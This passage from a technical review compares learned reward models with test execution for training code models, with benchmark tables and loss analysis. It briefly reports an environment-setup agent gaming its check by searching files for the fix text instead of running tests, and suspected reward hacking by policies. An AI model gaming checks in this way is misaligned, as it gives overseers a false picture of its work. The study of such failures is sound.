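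| Successful : failed | Calibration error, Flash | Calibration error, Max | Best-of-32, Flash | Best-of-32, Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2:1 | 0.080 | 0.121 | 62.0% | 71.0% |
| 1:1 | 0.132 | 0.157 | 60.8% | 70.2% |
| 1:2 | 0.235 | 0.371 | 61.0% | 69.4% |
| 1:4 | 0.185 | 0.299 | 61.6% | 71.8% |
| 1:8 | 0.349 | 0.541 | 60.2% | 70.6% |

They chose 2:1, the highest ratio that their supply of successful trajectories allowed. It gave the best calibration for both models. The ratio made little difference to best-of-32 results, where 1:4 did slightly better for Max.

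Much of the calibration effect may come from base rates. Flash solves 51.6% of these tasks in one attempt and Max solves 67.0%. At a ratio of 1:8, 11% of the training examples are successes, so the reward model learns to predict a low chance of success. The gaps between 11% and the two models' success rates are 0.41 and 0.56, close to the measured errors of 0.349 and 0.541. If this explanation is right, the best ratio depends on how often the policy succeeds, and a reward model could become less well calibrated as training improves the policy.

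Context length, the amount of text a model can process at once, mattered more for selection. Most earlier reward models for agents could process about 32,000 tokens, and only 12.5% of the trajectories fit. A trajectory that doesn't fit gets no score, so best-of-N can't select it. At 32,000 tokens, best-of-32 solved 67.4% of tasks for Max, hardly more than a single attempt. At 64,000 tokens, 88.3% of trajectories fit and the rate rose to 70.6%. At 256,000, all of them fit and it reached 74.4%.

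### Fresh and stored test results

CodeScaler and SWE-RM both get their correctness labels from tests. So if a problem already has tests, developers can either run them on a new program or predict the outcome with a reward model trained on other programs' test results.

Zhu and colleagues checked how well CodeScaler's predictions match test results. CodeScaler scored a correct program above an incorrect one 87.9% of the time, and its top-scoring program in a group of rollouts was correct 79.8% of the time. Both figures come from training Qwen3-8B-Base on DeepCoder. CodeScaler's own training pairs came from the same model and problems, so it may be less accurate on unfamiliar problems.

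Errors in the tests also end up in the labels. If weak tests pass a program that mishandles empty lists, that program enters the training data as a good example. Shum and colleagues believe that a large and varied dataset still lets the reward model learn a cleaner signal than its labels contain. This is plausible for errors peculiar to one task, but less so for errors that recur across many tasks, because the model can learn those as a pattern.

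A reward model is supposed to help when every program fails, but neither dataset labels which of two failing programs is closer to correct. The model has to learn that from comparisons between successes and failures. Both datasets also leave out correct solutions to the hardest problems, because CodeScaler can't form a pass-fail pair on a problem that the policy never solves, and SWE-RM removed such tasks. This may partly explain why Paul and colleagues found that most reward models can't distinguish degrees of partial correctness.

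### Pairs from programmers' edits

Paul and colleagues wanted labels for five qualities: correctness, speed, memory use, readability and security. Their main source was GitHub, where each saved change to a project is called a commit. If a commit fixes a memory leak, the file before and after the change forms a preference pair. The difficulty is finding commits that improve one quality and do nothing else. They proceeded as follows:

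1. Collect commits that change a single file in openly licensed projects.
2. Search for phrases linked to each quality, such as "memory leak" or "sql injection", and use the results to train a small classifier that finds more examples.
3. Keep only commits that the project accepted and didn't later undo.
4. Ask several language models to rate, from 1 to 5, how much the change improves the quality and how specific it is to that quality. Keep the commits on which they agree.
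5. Have a language model write a request that either version of the file could plausibly answer.

None of these steps runs the code, so the method works for files that depend on the rest of a project. But even a correctness label therefore depends on the programmer's judgement and the language models' interpretation of the change. The better file is always the later one, so a reward model might learn to favour signs of revision, such as extra checks, whether or not they help.

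Commits supplied just over a third of the 350,000 or so code pairs. The largest sources were:

| Source | Pairs | Better answer | Worse answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub commits | 126,586 | File after the change | File before the change |
| Code-search data | 77,153 | Code that matches the query | A near miss |
| Existing instruction data | 54,969 | Original answer | The same answer with bugs added by a language model |
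| Synthetic security fixes | 37,690 | Fixed code | Vulnerable code |
| Two efficiency datasets | 38,603 | Program at least five times as efficient | Slower or more memory-hungry program |

Most of the rest came from other programming-contest datasets, including 2,896 of CodeScaler's pairs. At least 49,000 labels in the full collection therefore depend on earlier program runs, so Themis-RM also learns partly from stored execution results.

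### Two stages and a stated criterion

Themis-RM comes in six sizes, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, each trained from a Qwen3 language model. The first training stage is two passes over about 110,000 general preference pairs, such as accepted and low-scoring answers from Stack Exchange. The second stage is one pass over the code pairs.

In both stages, an instruction before the task can state what to judge. It names a single quality in 65% of the examples and lists all of them in 20%, while the other 15% have no such instruction. The same program can therefore get different scores under different instructions. For example, the Fibonacci loop should beat the slow recursion when the instruction is to judge speed, but the two should score about the same when it is to judge correctness.

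On Paul and colleagues' own benchmark of about 8,900 pairs, the 8-billion-parameter model chose the better program 89.78% of the time when the instruction named the relevant quality. Accuracy fell to 88.16% when the instruction listed every quality. A version trained without any criteria reached 87.88%, so most of the benefit comes from naming one quality during scoring. A developer who wants to reward all five qualities would probably have to score each separately and decide how to weigh them.

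### Regularisers in the loss

Both stages use the Bradley–Terry loss with two extra terms. The intended formula is

loss = −log σ(r(better) − r(worse)) − λ log P(better answer) + μ (r(better) + r(worse))²,

where P(better answer) is the probability that the network, acting as a language model, gives to the preferred answer after reading the prompt.

The λ term preserves the network's ability to write the preferred answer as well as score it. A preference label records only which of two programs is better, and a network might fit many such labels using superficial clues. Training it to predict every token of the better program should help it retain what it has learned about code. Paul and colleagues added the term because they had collected most of their data in advance, which increases the risk of over-optimisation. They set λ to 0.4 in the first stage and 0.25 in the second.

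The μ term centres the scores around zero. Scores of 12 and 10 have the same Bradley–Terry loss as scores of 1 and −1, because the difference is 2 in both cases. With μ at 0.01, the value in an example from Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, the first pair has a penalty of 4.84 because its scores sum to 22, while the second has none because its scores sum to 0.

The formula printed in the Themis paper has the wrong sign on this term. Its minus sign applies to all three terms, so training would lower the loss by making the sum of the scores as large as possible. The error is almost certainly only in the printed formula. Paul and colleagues' appendix calls μ the "reward centering coefficient", which only makes sense for a penalty. They took the term from *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023), which has the same sign error in its formula but describes pushing the sum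 towards zero in its text. Themis-RM's training code is modified from TRL, a software library whose documentation says that the term "minimizes the squared sum of the rewards".

The term mainly removes the arbitrary constant in Bradley–Terry scores. Eisenstein and colleagues needed this to combine several reward models, since the median or minimum of their scores is meaningless if each model has its own constant. Paul and colleagues describe the term as limiting the size of the scores, but scores of 100 and −100 incur no penalty.

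Centring didn't make the Themis models easy to combine. When Paul and colleagues merged five models, each trained on one quality, accuracy was only 77.07%. They suspect that the models' scores were on different scales and that the centring was too weak to fix this. Setting μ to 0.1 or 0.5 lowered accuracy and particularly harmed the ranking of longer lists. This is probably because a strong penalty pushes scores that should differ closer together, since with three programs, every pair can sum to zero only if all three scores are zero.

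Removing both extra terms lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 89.78% to 87.23%, and skipping the first training stage as well lowered it to 85.14%. Because the two terms were removed together, the result doesn't show how much each contributed. These figures measure only the reward model's accuracy, while Paul and colleagues' claim of an "implicit regularizing effect" is about the policy that trains on the reward.

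### Scalar scores and written grades

CodeScaler and Themis-RM are scalar reward models, which means their last layer outputs a number. A generative judge is a language model that writes its verdict, often as reasoning followed by a grade. It can explain its decision, but a written grade usually has only a few possible values, so different programs often get the same grade.

Paul and colleagues found written grades too coarse for comparing code. R3-Qwen3-8B, a judge that reasons before it grades, chose the better program in 43.23% of pairs, while Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a scalar model of the same size, did so in 79.97%. LMUnit, a much larger generative judge, scored only 27.89%, though a generative judge from Nvidia scored 71.67%. Guessing would give 50%, so R3 and LMUnit probably produced many ties, which counted as errors, rather than ranking most pairs backwards. The models also differ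 in their training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of written grades.

Ties would be a particular problem in GRPO. If a judge gives all eight rollouts a score of 4 out of 5, the policy learns no more than when all eight fail their tests. The judge has also used extra computing time to write out its reasoning.

Although SWE-RM is a generative model, it avoids a coarse scale by computing its score from the probabilities of YES and NO. These probabilities can separate two trajectories that would both get a YES, whereas the word alone would allow only two scores, like a pass-or-fail test.

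## Which programming languages and code qualities can each reward judge?

Paul and colleagues argue for reward models largely because tests need code that runs and rarely measure anything except correctness. The first reason has weakened because coding agents can now set up and test real projects in many languages. The second is stronger, although most of the evidence for it comes from one benchmark.

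### What tests need

The Fibonacci function is easy to test because it needs nothing except Python. Suppose the task is instead a function that applies a discount to an order in an online shop. Before a test can score it, somebody has to supply:

- the shop's own code, which defines what an order is
- any outside libraries, in versions that work together
- a compiler or interpreter, and perhaps a database
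- example orders to use as inputs
- the correct total for each order.

Most real code has dependencies like these, so Paul and colleagues think tests leave much of it out. They worry particularly about Rust, Go and Swift because of how these languages compile. Python reports a missing definition only when it reaches the line that needs it, so one function can often run without the rest of its project. A Go compiler checks a whole package at once, and a single undefined type stops the build. Rust and Swift also compile in larger units, called crates and modules.

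This makes it hard to test a fragment cut out of a Go or Rust project. Complete programs in those languages can still be tested, and so can a fragment that is put back into its project.

### Complete programs in any language

If a program reads its input as text and prints its answer, a test doesn't need to know which language the program uses. Boruch-Gruszecki, Zi and colleagues (2025), in *Agnostics*, built a training system on this idea:

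1. A language model rewrites existing problems so that they involve only text input and output. For example, an MBPP problem that asks for a Python function to identify non-prime numbers becomes a request to read a whole number and print True or False.
2. A configuration file of four or five lines gives the commands for installing the language and running a program, along with a short prompt.
3. GRPO trains the policy with a reward of 1 if the program prints the expected output for every example and 0 otherwise.

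Adding OCaml and Fortran took about an hour each. Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues then used 5,369 contest problems to train a separate copy of Qwen3 4B for each of five languages that are rare in public code. The table shows the percentage of attempts that solved problems from an adapted version of LiveCodeBench.

| Language | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Lua | 11 | 23 |
| Julia | 10 | 22 |
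| R | 10 | 15 |
| OCaml | 1 | 7 |
| Fortran | 0 | 15 |

The Fortran result is surprising because the model had almost no successes to learn from. Before training, only 0.09% of its attempts at the training problems passed. At that rate, at most about 3% of groups of 32 rollouts contain a success, so GRPO has nothing to learn from in nearly every group. Training the same model to imitate about 2,000 Fortran solutions written by Claude Sonnet 4 worked less well than GRPO. It reached only 3%, although Sonnet itself scored 12%. Some minimum level of ability does seem necessary, since two smaller models, Qwen3 1.7B and Llama 3.2 3B, didn't improve on these problems.

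A rare language is therefore not much of an obstacle to execution rewards for complete programs. But the method only covers problems with a single right answer that a program can print. The discount function doesn't fit this format because it has to work with the rest of the shop's code.

### Whole projects

To test the discount function, a developer has to get the shop's project running. *SWE-Hub* (2026) lists the usual difficulties: projects mix several build tools, their dependencies change over time, and each may have its own test command and result format. Engineers used to do much of this setup by hand, but several groups now use language-model agents for it.

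The largest of these efforts is *SWE-Universe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). It starts from pull requests (proposed changes to a project) that contain both a fix and new tests. An agent installs the project and writes a script that runs the tests. The script has to fail on the code without the fix and pass with it. If it doesn't, the agent can try again, which raised the success rate from 82.6% to 94% on one sample.

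An agent can satisfy this rule without running anything, by searching the source files for the text of the fix. A second check, by a language model, therefore rejects scripts that only look for text. With this check in place, Chen and colleagues measured success on about 40 pull requests from each of several language groups:

| Language | Working test environments |
|---|---|
| Python | 85% |
| JavaScript and TypeScript | 85% |
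| Rust | 83% |
| Java | 83% |
| Go | 80% |
| C# | 70% |
| C and C++ | 58% |

Each group has so few pull requests that the differences between Python, Rust and Go could easily be due to chance. C and C++ were the hardest languages, and there is no sign that Rust and Go are especially hard, although the argument about compilation implies they would be.

The full run produced 807,693 environments from more than 52,000 projects. Other groups have built smaller collections that cover more named languages. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes over 100,000 environments in 12 languages, after better tools raised the success rate from 16.5% to 57.2%. *DockSmith* (2026) describes 30,000 environments in more than 20 languages.

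By these numbers, runnable environments are no longer scarcer than labels for reward models. Paul and colleagues collected about 28 million single-file commits, of which about 8 million belonged to pull requests that projects had accepted. Only 126,586 became training pairs, but the filters were strict, so the rest weren't necessarily useless. But a trained reward model can score programs for new tasks, while an environment scores only attempts at its own task.

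Building environments also excludes a lot of code. Chen and colleagues began with 33.3 million pull requests and kept about 1 million. They dropped very large changes and any change without tests, and prioritised pull requests linked to a reported issue. Many of the rejected pull requests might have run, but running code doesn't provide a reward without tests to specify the correct behaviour. Someone then has to write those tests, and using language models to do so brings the problems that Rajan found.

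Agents still fail to build some projects. *EnvAgent* (Cheng and Low, 2026) tested its system on 54 scientific and open-source projects in seven languages. The system produced a running environment for 43.5 of them on average across four language models, compared with 23.5 for Codex and Claude Code. Even the better system failed on about a fifth of the projects.

An environment that runs may still be a poor one. *HerAgent* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2026) notes that earlier work often counted a setup as successful if the dependencies installed or some of the tests ran. A test command can also finish without an error because it found no tests. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* guards against this by requiring that more than 90% of the expected tests appear and that they give the same results on repeated runs. Even after their own checks, Chen and colleagues found vague task descriptions and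 tests that didn't match them, the same kinds of fault that OpenAI found in SWE-bench.

Whether execution can provide a reward now depends less on the programming language than on whether the code belongs to a project that builds and has suitable tests. Plenty of code still isn't in such a project, and for that code a reward model may be the only automatic option.

### Speed and memory

Execution can measure speed directly, but ordinary correctness tests aren't designed to measure it. The recursive Fibonacci program makes only 177 function calls to compute fib(10), which takes almost no time. It is obviously slower than the loop at fib(50), so a speed reward needs inputs large enough to expose slow code.

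Timing is also noisy, because the same program can take slightly longer when the computer is busy with other work. Paul and colleagues warn that runtime rewards are unreliable unless the code runs in a tightly controlled, emulated environment. An emulator imitates a processor in software, so it can estimate a program's running time regardless of what else the machine is doing.

GRPO can turn small timing errors into large advantages. Suppose four programs each take 100 milliseconds, but the measurements are 98, 101, 100 and 101. If a shorter time earns a higher reward, the advantages are +1.63, −0.82, 0 and −0.82. The policy gets a full-sized update even though no program is faster than the others. These errors are random, so they should mostly cancel out over many updates, but they still slow learning. Treating small time differences as ties would avoid most of the problem.

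A reward model avoids timing noise by judging speed from the code, but its training labels still come largely from timing. In many of the Themis speed pairs, one program ran at least five times as efficiently as the other. Such large gaps make the labels reliable, but they leave the reward model with fewer examples of 10% or 20% differences, which timing noise is most likely to hide.

A test harness can record a program's peak memory use, but a slow leak may not show up in a one-second test. A human reader or a reward model might notice that the code never releases the memory.

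### Readability

Tests don't measure readability, because renaming every variable to a single letter doesn't change what a program does. Static analysis, which inspects code without running it, can flag some readability problems, such as unused variables and functions that are too long. It can't easily tell whether "total" is an accurate name for a variable or whether a comment explains anything useful. These judgements depend on meaning and convention, so they seem well suited to a reward model. But they are hard to label, because programmers disagree about style and can't settle the disagreement by running the code.

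### Security

A test reveals a security flaw only if it tries to exploit that flaw. Most tests use valid inputs, such as an ordinary user name, while an attacker might enter a database command. Developers can write tests that attack the code, but they have to think of each attack in advance.

*Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* (Wu, Du and colleagues, 2026) argues that static analysers, the obvious alternative to a learned reward model, make poor training rewards. They recognise only a fixed set of weaknesses and languages, they are slow when a training step produces thousands of programs, and many of them need code that compiles. Paul and colleagues add that analysers mostly match surface patterns and miss flaws that depend on other parts of a project.

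A security analyser that flags no problems gives the model nothing to learn from. *SecureCodeRL* (Sijwali and Saha, 2026) combined a reward for working code with one based on Bandit, a security analyser for Python, but Bandit flagged no problems in the paper's small evaluation. If that happens across a whole group of rollouts, every program gets the same security score, which GRPO removes when it subtracts the group mean.

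Wu and colleagues trained a reward model to do the job instead. They started with Qwen3-8B, trained it on explanations written by GPT-4.1, and then used reinforcement learning on labelled examples of secure and vulnerable code. The model reads a program and the name of one type of weakness, writes out its reasoning, and decides whether the program has that weakness. The weakness to check for is known in advance because each of the 24,000 training prompts invites a particular mistake. For example, a prompt might ask for a login page in a way that makes an unsafe database query likely.

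Across four benchmarks, the reward model caught 81% of the vulnerable programs, and 59% of its warnings were correct. Overall, it did slightly better than GPT-4.1 but is far from reliable. If half of the programs are vulnerable, it also flags about 56% of the secure ones, so J, the difference between the two rates, is only about 0.25. Tools like Bandit did worse in the same comparison. A reward with a low positive J can still train a policy if the policy doesn't learn to exploit the reward's errors.

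A reward for security alone would favour an empty program, which has no vulnerabilities. The prompts have no tests to check that the code works, so Wu and colleagues add points when a program is similar in length and structure to the answer the policy gave before training. A secure program with the same length and structure as that answer earns 8 points, a vulnerable one earns 2, and an empty one earns −3.

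This is a crude substitute for testing, since a program can keep its structure and still stop working. But for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the functionality score fell only from 57.3% to 56.3%, while the share of secure programs rose from 47.6% to 54.0%. A combined measure, which credits working code only when it is secure, rose from 32.5% to 35.8%. Two earlier methods, SafeCoder and ProSec, lowered it to about 20% because they made the policy worse at writing working code.

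Removing the vulnerability reward cut the share of secure programs by 6.0 points, nearly the whole gain. So the reward model, despite its many errors, contributed something that the other parts of the reward didn't. The improvement in the combined measure is less certain. That measure rose by another half a point when Wu and colleagues removed the reward for structural similarity, so small differences in it may not mean much. On one of the two security benchmarks, a language model also judged whether the code worked.

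### A benchmark for five qualities

That experiment covers only two qualities, security and whether the code works. Paul and colleagues built Themis-CodeRewardBench to compare reward models more broadly. It has 8,866 preference pairs in C, C#, C++, Go, Java, JavaScript, Python and Ruby. Each pair tests one of five qualities, and a reward model gets credit if it scores the better program higher.

| Reward model | Average | Correctness | Speed | Memory | Readability | Security |
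|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Themis-RM-32B | 91.8% | 94.3% | 85.0% | 95.2% | 87.6% | 94.6% |
| Themis-RM-8B | 89.8% | 91.8% | 83.7% | 92.0% | 86.1% | 93.3% |
| Athene-RM-70B | 81.2% | 87.7% | 67.1% | 77.2% | 75.5% | 78.3% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 80.0% | 87.3% | 64.6% | 71.6% | 75.1% | 75.0% |
| CodeScaler-8B | 79.1% | 87.4% | 61.3% | 72.3% | 73.5% | 73.3% |

Athene-RM-70B, a general-purpose reward model, was the best of the earlier models. It was right on 67% to 78% of the pairs for qualities such as speed and security, without special training for them. Paul and colleagues describe existing reward models as largely unusable for these qualities and often no better than chance, but that is true of only some of the models they tested.

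CodeScaler's scores show that a reward model may learn little about other qualities from test results. It was about as accurate on correctness as the Skywork model it started from (in the row above), but less accurate on speed, readability and security. A pass or a failure doesn't show which of two working programs is faster, so there was no reason to expect training on test results to improve CodeScaler's accuracy on speed.

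The average understates the differences between models because 54% of the pairs test correctness, where all five models do well. If each quality counted equally, Themis-RM-32B would score 91.3%, Athene 77.1% and CodeScaler 73.5%.

### Where the pairs come from

Themis-RM has an advantage over the other models on this benchmark because about 39% of the pairs come from the same procedure for collecting GitHub commits that supplied much of its training data. Paul and colleagues took the training commits from before March 2019 and the benchmark commits from June 2019 to January 2021, with no project appearing in both. This prevents Themis-RM from succeeding by memorising examples, but the model can still benefit from learning how the procedure chooses them.

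The results look different when split by source. The table below combines the scores that Paul and colleagues give for each dataset.

| Quality | Commit pairs | Themis-RM-32B | Athene-RM-70B | Other pairs | Themis-RM-32B | Athene-RM-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 825 | 93.2% | 79.9% | 3,953 | 94.5% | 89.3% |
| Speed | 238 | 90.3% | 73.5% | 1,071 | 83.8% | 65.6% |
| Memory | 252 | 96.0% | 78.2% | 37 | 89.2% | 70.3% |
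| Readability | 1,371 | 90.2% | 77.5% | 128 | 59.4% | 53.9% |
| Security | 769 | 94.0% | 77.4% | 222 | 96.4% | 81.5% |

Themis-RM's lead over Athene in speed, memory and security is about as large on the other pairs as on the commits. Some of those pairs are still close to the training data, because Themis-RM was also trained on the training portions of two of the three other speed datasets. The third, EvalPerf, is a fairer test. Themis-RM's lead is smaller there, with Themis-RM-32B choosing the faster program in 86.3% of pairs and Athene in 74.5%. The result for memory is encouraging but rests on only 37 pairs.

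Readability is the weak point for Themis-RM. On the 128 pairs from outside the commit procedure, Themis-RM-32B was right 59.4% of the time (95% interval about 51% to 68%). These pairs are Python changes that fixed maintainability problems detected by CodeQL, a static analyser. They seem to be harder, since Athene's accuracy also fell by more than 20 points. But Themis-RM's accuracy fell further, and its lead over Athene shrank from 13 points to about 5. A general-purpose model with only 1.8 billion parameters scored 67.2%, higher than any Themis model.

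It is also unclear what the readability labels measure. Those on the commit pairs depend on the opinions of programmers and language models, and nobody timed programmers to see which version they understood faster. A high score therefore shows that the reward model agrees with their combined opinions. That might be enough for training a policy to follow common conventions, but if the labelling models all tend to rate code with, say, long comments as more readable, the reward model could learn to do the same.

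The speed labels have a firmer basis because most come from running the programs, as do many correctness labels. For these qualities, the reward model predicts a measurement that someone with the right environment could check.

The benchmark provides little evidence about the languages that Paul and colleagues use to argue against execution. Neither the benchmark nor the code pairs used to train Themis-RM include Rust or Swift. The benchmark does include 726 Go pairs, on which Themis-RM-32B scored 93.9%, but almost two-thirds of them are contest programs or short standalone functions, which tests can already judge.

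### Learning one quality at a time

Paul and colleagues trained separate versions of the 8-billion-parameter model, each on pairs for a single quality, to see whether skill at judging one quality carries over to another. Each row below shows one version.

| Trained on | Correctness | Speed | Memory | Readability | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five qualities | 91.8% | 83.7% | 92.0% | 86.1% | 93.3% |
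| Correctness only | 90.3% | 58.8% | 70.1% | 62.3% | 75.6% |
| Speed only | 74.9% | 82.7% | 66.5% | 60.2% | 69.3% |
| Memory only | 70.0% | 67.8% | 83.7% | 56.3% | 68.7% |
| Readability only | 76.6% | 60.2% | 70.6% | 71.1% | 67.7% |
| Security only | 78.7% | 60.1% | 73.1% | 58.8% | 87.3% |

The version trained only on correctness was poor at judging speed, much like CodeScaler. This makes sense because a slow program can still be correct. It was better at judging security, perhaps because a missing input check is often both a bug and a vulnerability.

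The version trained on all the data was best in every column, even against the specialized versions. The gain was largest for readability, where accuracy rose from 71.1% to 86.1%. Paul and colleagues conclude that training on several qualities together improves the model's judgment of each. That may be right, but the full version was also trained on far more data, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of variety from that of quantity.

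The table also suggests that reward models don't simply learn to recognise revised code in the commit data. A model that did so would do well on commit pairs of every kind, but the specialists don't. For instance, the memory specialist scored only 56.3% on readability, where more than 90% of the pairs come from commits.

Naming the quality in the instruction also raised accuracy by 4.0 points on readability but only 1.2 points on correctness, compared with a version of the model trained and used without any stated criterion. A likely reason is that a reward model scores working code higher by default, so telling it to judge correctness helps less.

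### Learning one language at a time

Paul and colleagues also varied the languages while keeping the number of training pairs at 50,000. The table leaves out Ruby.

| Trained on | C | C# | C++ | Go | Java | JavaScript | Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All eight languages | 84.6% | 82.9% | 83.6% | 88.0% | 87.1% | 83.6% | 85.2% |
| Python only | 72.1% | 69.5% | 69.8% | 72.6% | 73.5% | 83.4% | 86.0% |
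| Java only | 80.3% | 78.5% | 79.6% | 75.4% | 87.9% | 82.1% | 81.4% |

They interpret this as a difference between statically and dynamically typed languages. In Java, C and Go, the compiler determines each variable's type before the program runs, while Python and JavaScript determine types at run time. The Python-trained model did well on JavaScript but badly on the statically typed languages. The Java-trained model did much better than the Python-trained one on C, C# and C++.

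But this pattern has exceptions. The Java-trained model was nearly as good as the Python-trained one on JavaScript, and it did better on JavaScript and Python than on C# or Go. Java may be the better single language to learn from. The Java-trained model did worst on Go, even though Go belongs to the same family as Java.

The Go column is the best guide to how a reward model would do on a language with no training pairs. Both single-language models scored in the seventies, while the model trained on some Go scored 88.0%. A reward model would probably still do better than guessing on Rust or Swift, but these results suggest it would be less accurate than on languages it was trained on. Adding a language to Agnostics takes about an hour, while adding one to a reward model may require thousands of new preference pairs.

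Zhu and colleagues tested transfer more practically by having Qwen3-8B write eight answers to each problem in HumanEval-X, a set of short programming tasks available in five languages, and using a reward model to choose one answer per problem.

| Language | One attempt | Best of 8, Skywork | Best of 8, CodeScaler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 30.7% | 34.1% | 34.8% |
| C++ | 28.0% | 32.9% | 33.2% |
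| Java | 26.8% | 32.9% | 34.8% |
| JavaScript | 24.4% | 25.6% | 25.6% |
| Go | 21.4% | 24.4% | 25.0% |

CodeScaler improved on a single attempt in every language, by 1.2 to 8.0 points. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to CodeScaler having learned features that correct code shares across languages, such as careful handling of unusual inputs. However, Skywork already achieved most of the gain. The largest difference between the two reward models, on Java, was about three of HumanEval-X's 164 problems in that language. CodeScaler's ability to judge several languages probably comes mainly from the broad training that Skywork and its underlying language model had already received.

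### From ranking to training

A reward model that ranks pairs well should make a better training reward, and Paul and colleagues cite earlier work that found a strong correlation between the two. But their main experiments don't train a policy on Themis-RM's scores, so its advantage in judging speed, memory use and readability hasn't yet been shown to improve those qualities in generated programs. Higher pairwise accuracy also doesn't guarantee better training results. Skywork scored slightly higher than CodeScaler on Themis-CodeRewardBench, but when Zhu and colleagues used each as a reward for Qwen3-8B-Base, the policy trained with CodeScaler learned to solve far more problems.

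## Can a reward model replace tests during training?

In *ACECODER*, Zeng, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained policies with both kinds of reward on the same problems. They had GPT-4o-mini write about 20 tests for each of 124,000 Python problems and kept the tests that a stronger model's solution passed. This left 87,149 problems with about 16 tests each. The first reward was 1 if a program passed all the tests for its problem and 0 otherwise. The second came from AceCodeRM, a reward model they trained on about 300,000 preference pairs labeled using the tests.

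They then trained three 7-billion-parameter models with each reward, on a harder quarter of the problems. The table shows the average of nine benchmark scores.

| Starting model | Before training | Trained with AceCodeRM | Trained with tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 49.6 | 51.5 | 50.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Base | 44.4 | 49.1 | 52.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct | 55.2 | 55.3 | 55.9 |

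Zhu and colleagues cite this work as evidence that reward models had failed to match tests, but only the middle row shows a clear loss. The other two rows have gaps of 0.6 points, in opposite directions, and each score comes from a single training run.

In the middle row, AceCodeRM raised the score on HumanEval's short functions from 61.6 to 83.5, and tests raised it about as much, to 84.1. The difference between the two rewards came from harder benchmarks. On LiveCodeBench, AceCodeRM lowered the score from 28.7 to 25.7, while tests left it almost unchanged at 28.5. On one part of BigCodeBench, which requires programs to use outside libraries, AceCodeRM lowered the score from 45.8 to 41.9 and tests raised it to 48.6.

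Zeng and colleagues suspect reward hacking, but they don't show AceCodeRM's scores rising as the policy got worse. AceCodeRM may instead have judged the base model's programs less accurately because its training pairs came from the Instruct version.

AceCodeRM was more useful for choosing between finished programs than as a training reward. Using it to pick the best of 16 programs from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct raised the average score from 55.2 to 57.6, while training the same model with it as the reward raised the average only to 55.3.

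An earlier comparison, in *DeepSeek-Coder-V2* (2024), favoured the reward model. DeepSeek's developers trained a reward model on test results and used it because some problems had too few tests. The paper reports that, as a training reward, it "clearly outperforms" the raw pass-or-fail signal on two in-house sets of LeetCode problems. The evidence is a single chart, but the developers used the reward model in all their later experiments.

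The usual advice is still to use tests. The survey *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026) recommends basing the reward on execution whenever tests are available and keeping preference-based rewards for secondary goals such as reasoning quality.

### CodeScaler against tests

CodeScaler is the strongest evidence against that advice. Zhu and colleagues trained two base models with GRPO on DeepCoder's 24,000 problems, changing only the source of the reward. Each run used 250 updates, eight rollouts per problem and a small KL penalty. Each trained policy then attempted every problem in four benchmarks eight times. The table shows the average percentage of attempts that succeeded.

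| Reward | Qwen3-8B-Base | Qwen3-14B-Base |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 24.96 | 31.79 |
| Tests | 37.01 | 39.12 |
| CodeScaler | 38.56 | 43.35 |
| AceCodeRM | 33.19 | 38.17 |
| Skywork | 29.33 | 35.08 |

CodeScaler was the only reward model to beat tests. For the 8B model, its largest gain was on CodeForces, a set of contest problems, where the model scored 19.6 when trained with CodeScaler and 16.4 when trained with tests. The two rewards did equally well on the beginner-level MBPP problems.

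CodeScaler's larger lead on the 14B model may partly reflect a weak test-based run. After training with the test-based reward, the 14B model scored 75.5 on MBPP, slightly below the smaller model's 76.0 with the same reward. Training with CodeScaler brought the 14B model to 81.6. Without MBPP, CodeScaler still leads by 3.6 points across the other three benchmarks.

Zhu and colleagues give no results for repeated runs, which makes the 8B model's 1.55-point lead harder to judge. *ExecuCritic* (Cao and He, 2026), which adds a learned critic to test results, reports standard deviations of 0.5 to 0.9 points across three runs on individual benchmarks. Random variation of that size could explain a one-point gap on one benchmark, but it's less likely to explain a 1.55-point lead averaged over four.

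Zhu and colleagues attribute CodeScaler's advantage over the test reward to its graded scores. This is plausible, but their test reward was pass-or-fail, and they didn't try giving partial credit or replacing problems on which all eight rollouts got the same result. Either change might have narrowed the gap without a reward model.

### Choosing answers and training policies

Zhu and colleagues also trained smaller versions of CodeScaler. For each reward model, the table shows how well it chose the best of eight programs and how well Qwen3-8B-Base performed after training on its scores. Both columns are averages over the same four benchmarks.

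| Reward model | Best of 8 | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 8B | 41.17 | 29.33 |
| AceCodeRM, 7B | 40.48 | 33.19 |
| CodeScaler, 1.7B | 38.16 | 35.40 |
| CodeScaler, 4B | 39.82 | 37.20 |
| CodeScaler, 8B | 44.15 | 38.56 |

The smallest CodeScaler (1.7B) was the worst at choosing answers, yet it trained a much better policy than Skywork or AceCodeRM did. Skywork was second-best at choosing answers but trained the weakest policy. Only the 8B CodeScaler had the same rank on both measures, which was first. The policy trained with the 4B CodeScaler roughly matched the 37.01 reached by training with tests, while the one trained with the 1.7B version fell short.

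One reason for the mismatch may be that all three CodeScaler models learned from programs that Qwen3-8B-Base wrote during training, so their training data included that policy's mistakes. A different policy wrote the programs for the best-of-8 comparison. Two extra steps that Skywork lacked also helped CodeScaler.

### Keeping training stable

The first extra step is the syntax check, which gives a reward of 0 to any answer without a single block of code that parses. Training on tests doesn't need this step, because code that doesn't parse fails the tests anyway.

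Raw Bradley–Terry scores can be negative, so with this check alone, the policy could earn more by writing unparseable code, which scores 0, than by making a poor attempt. At the start of training, 32% of the 8B model's rollouts had negative scores.

The second step, the softplus function ln(1 + e^z), prevents this by making every valid program's score positive. It barely changes high scores, so programs scoring 10 and 8 remain about 2 points apart. It pushes low scores close together, turning −2 into 0.127 and −5 into 0.007. The policy still gets more reward for the better of two poor programs, but the difference is small unless GRPO's division by the standard deviation enlarges it again.

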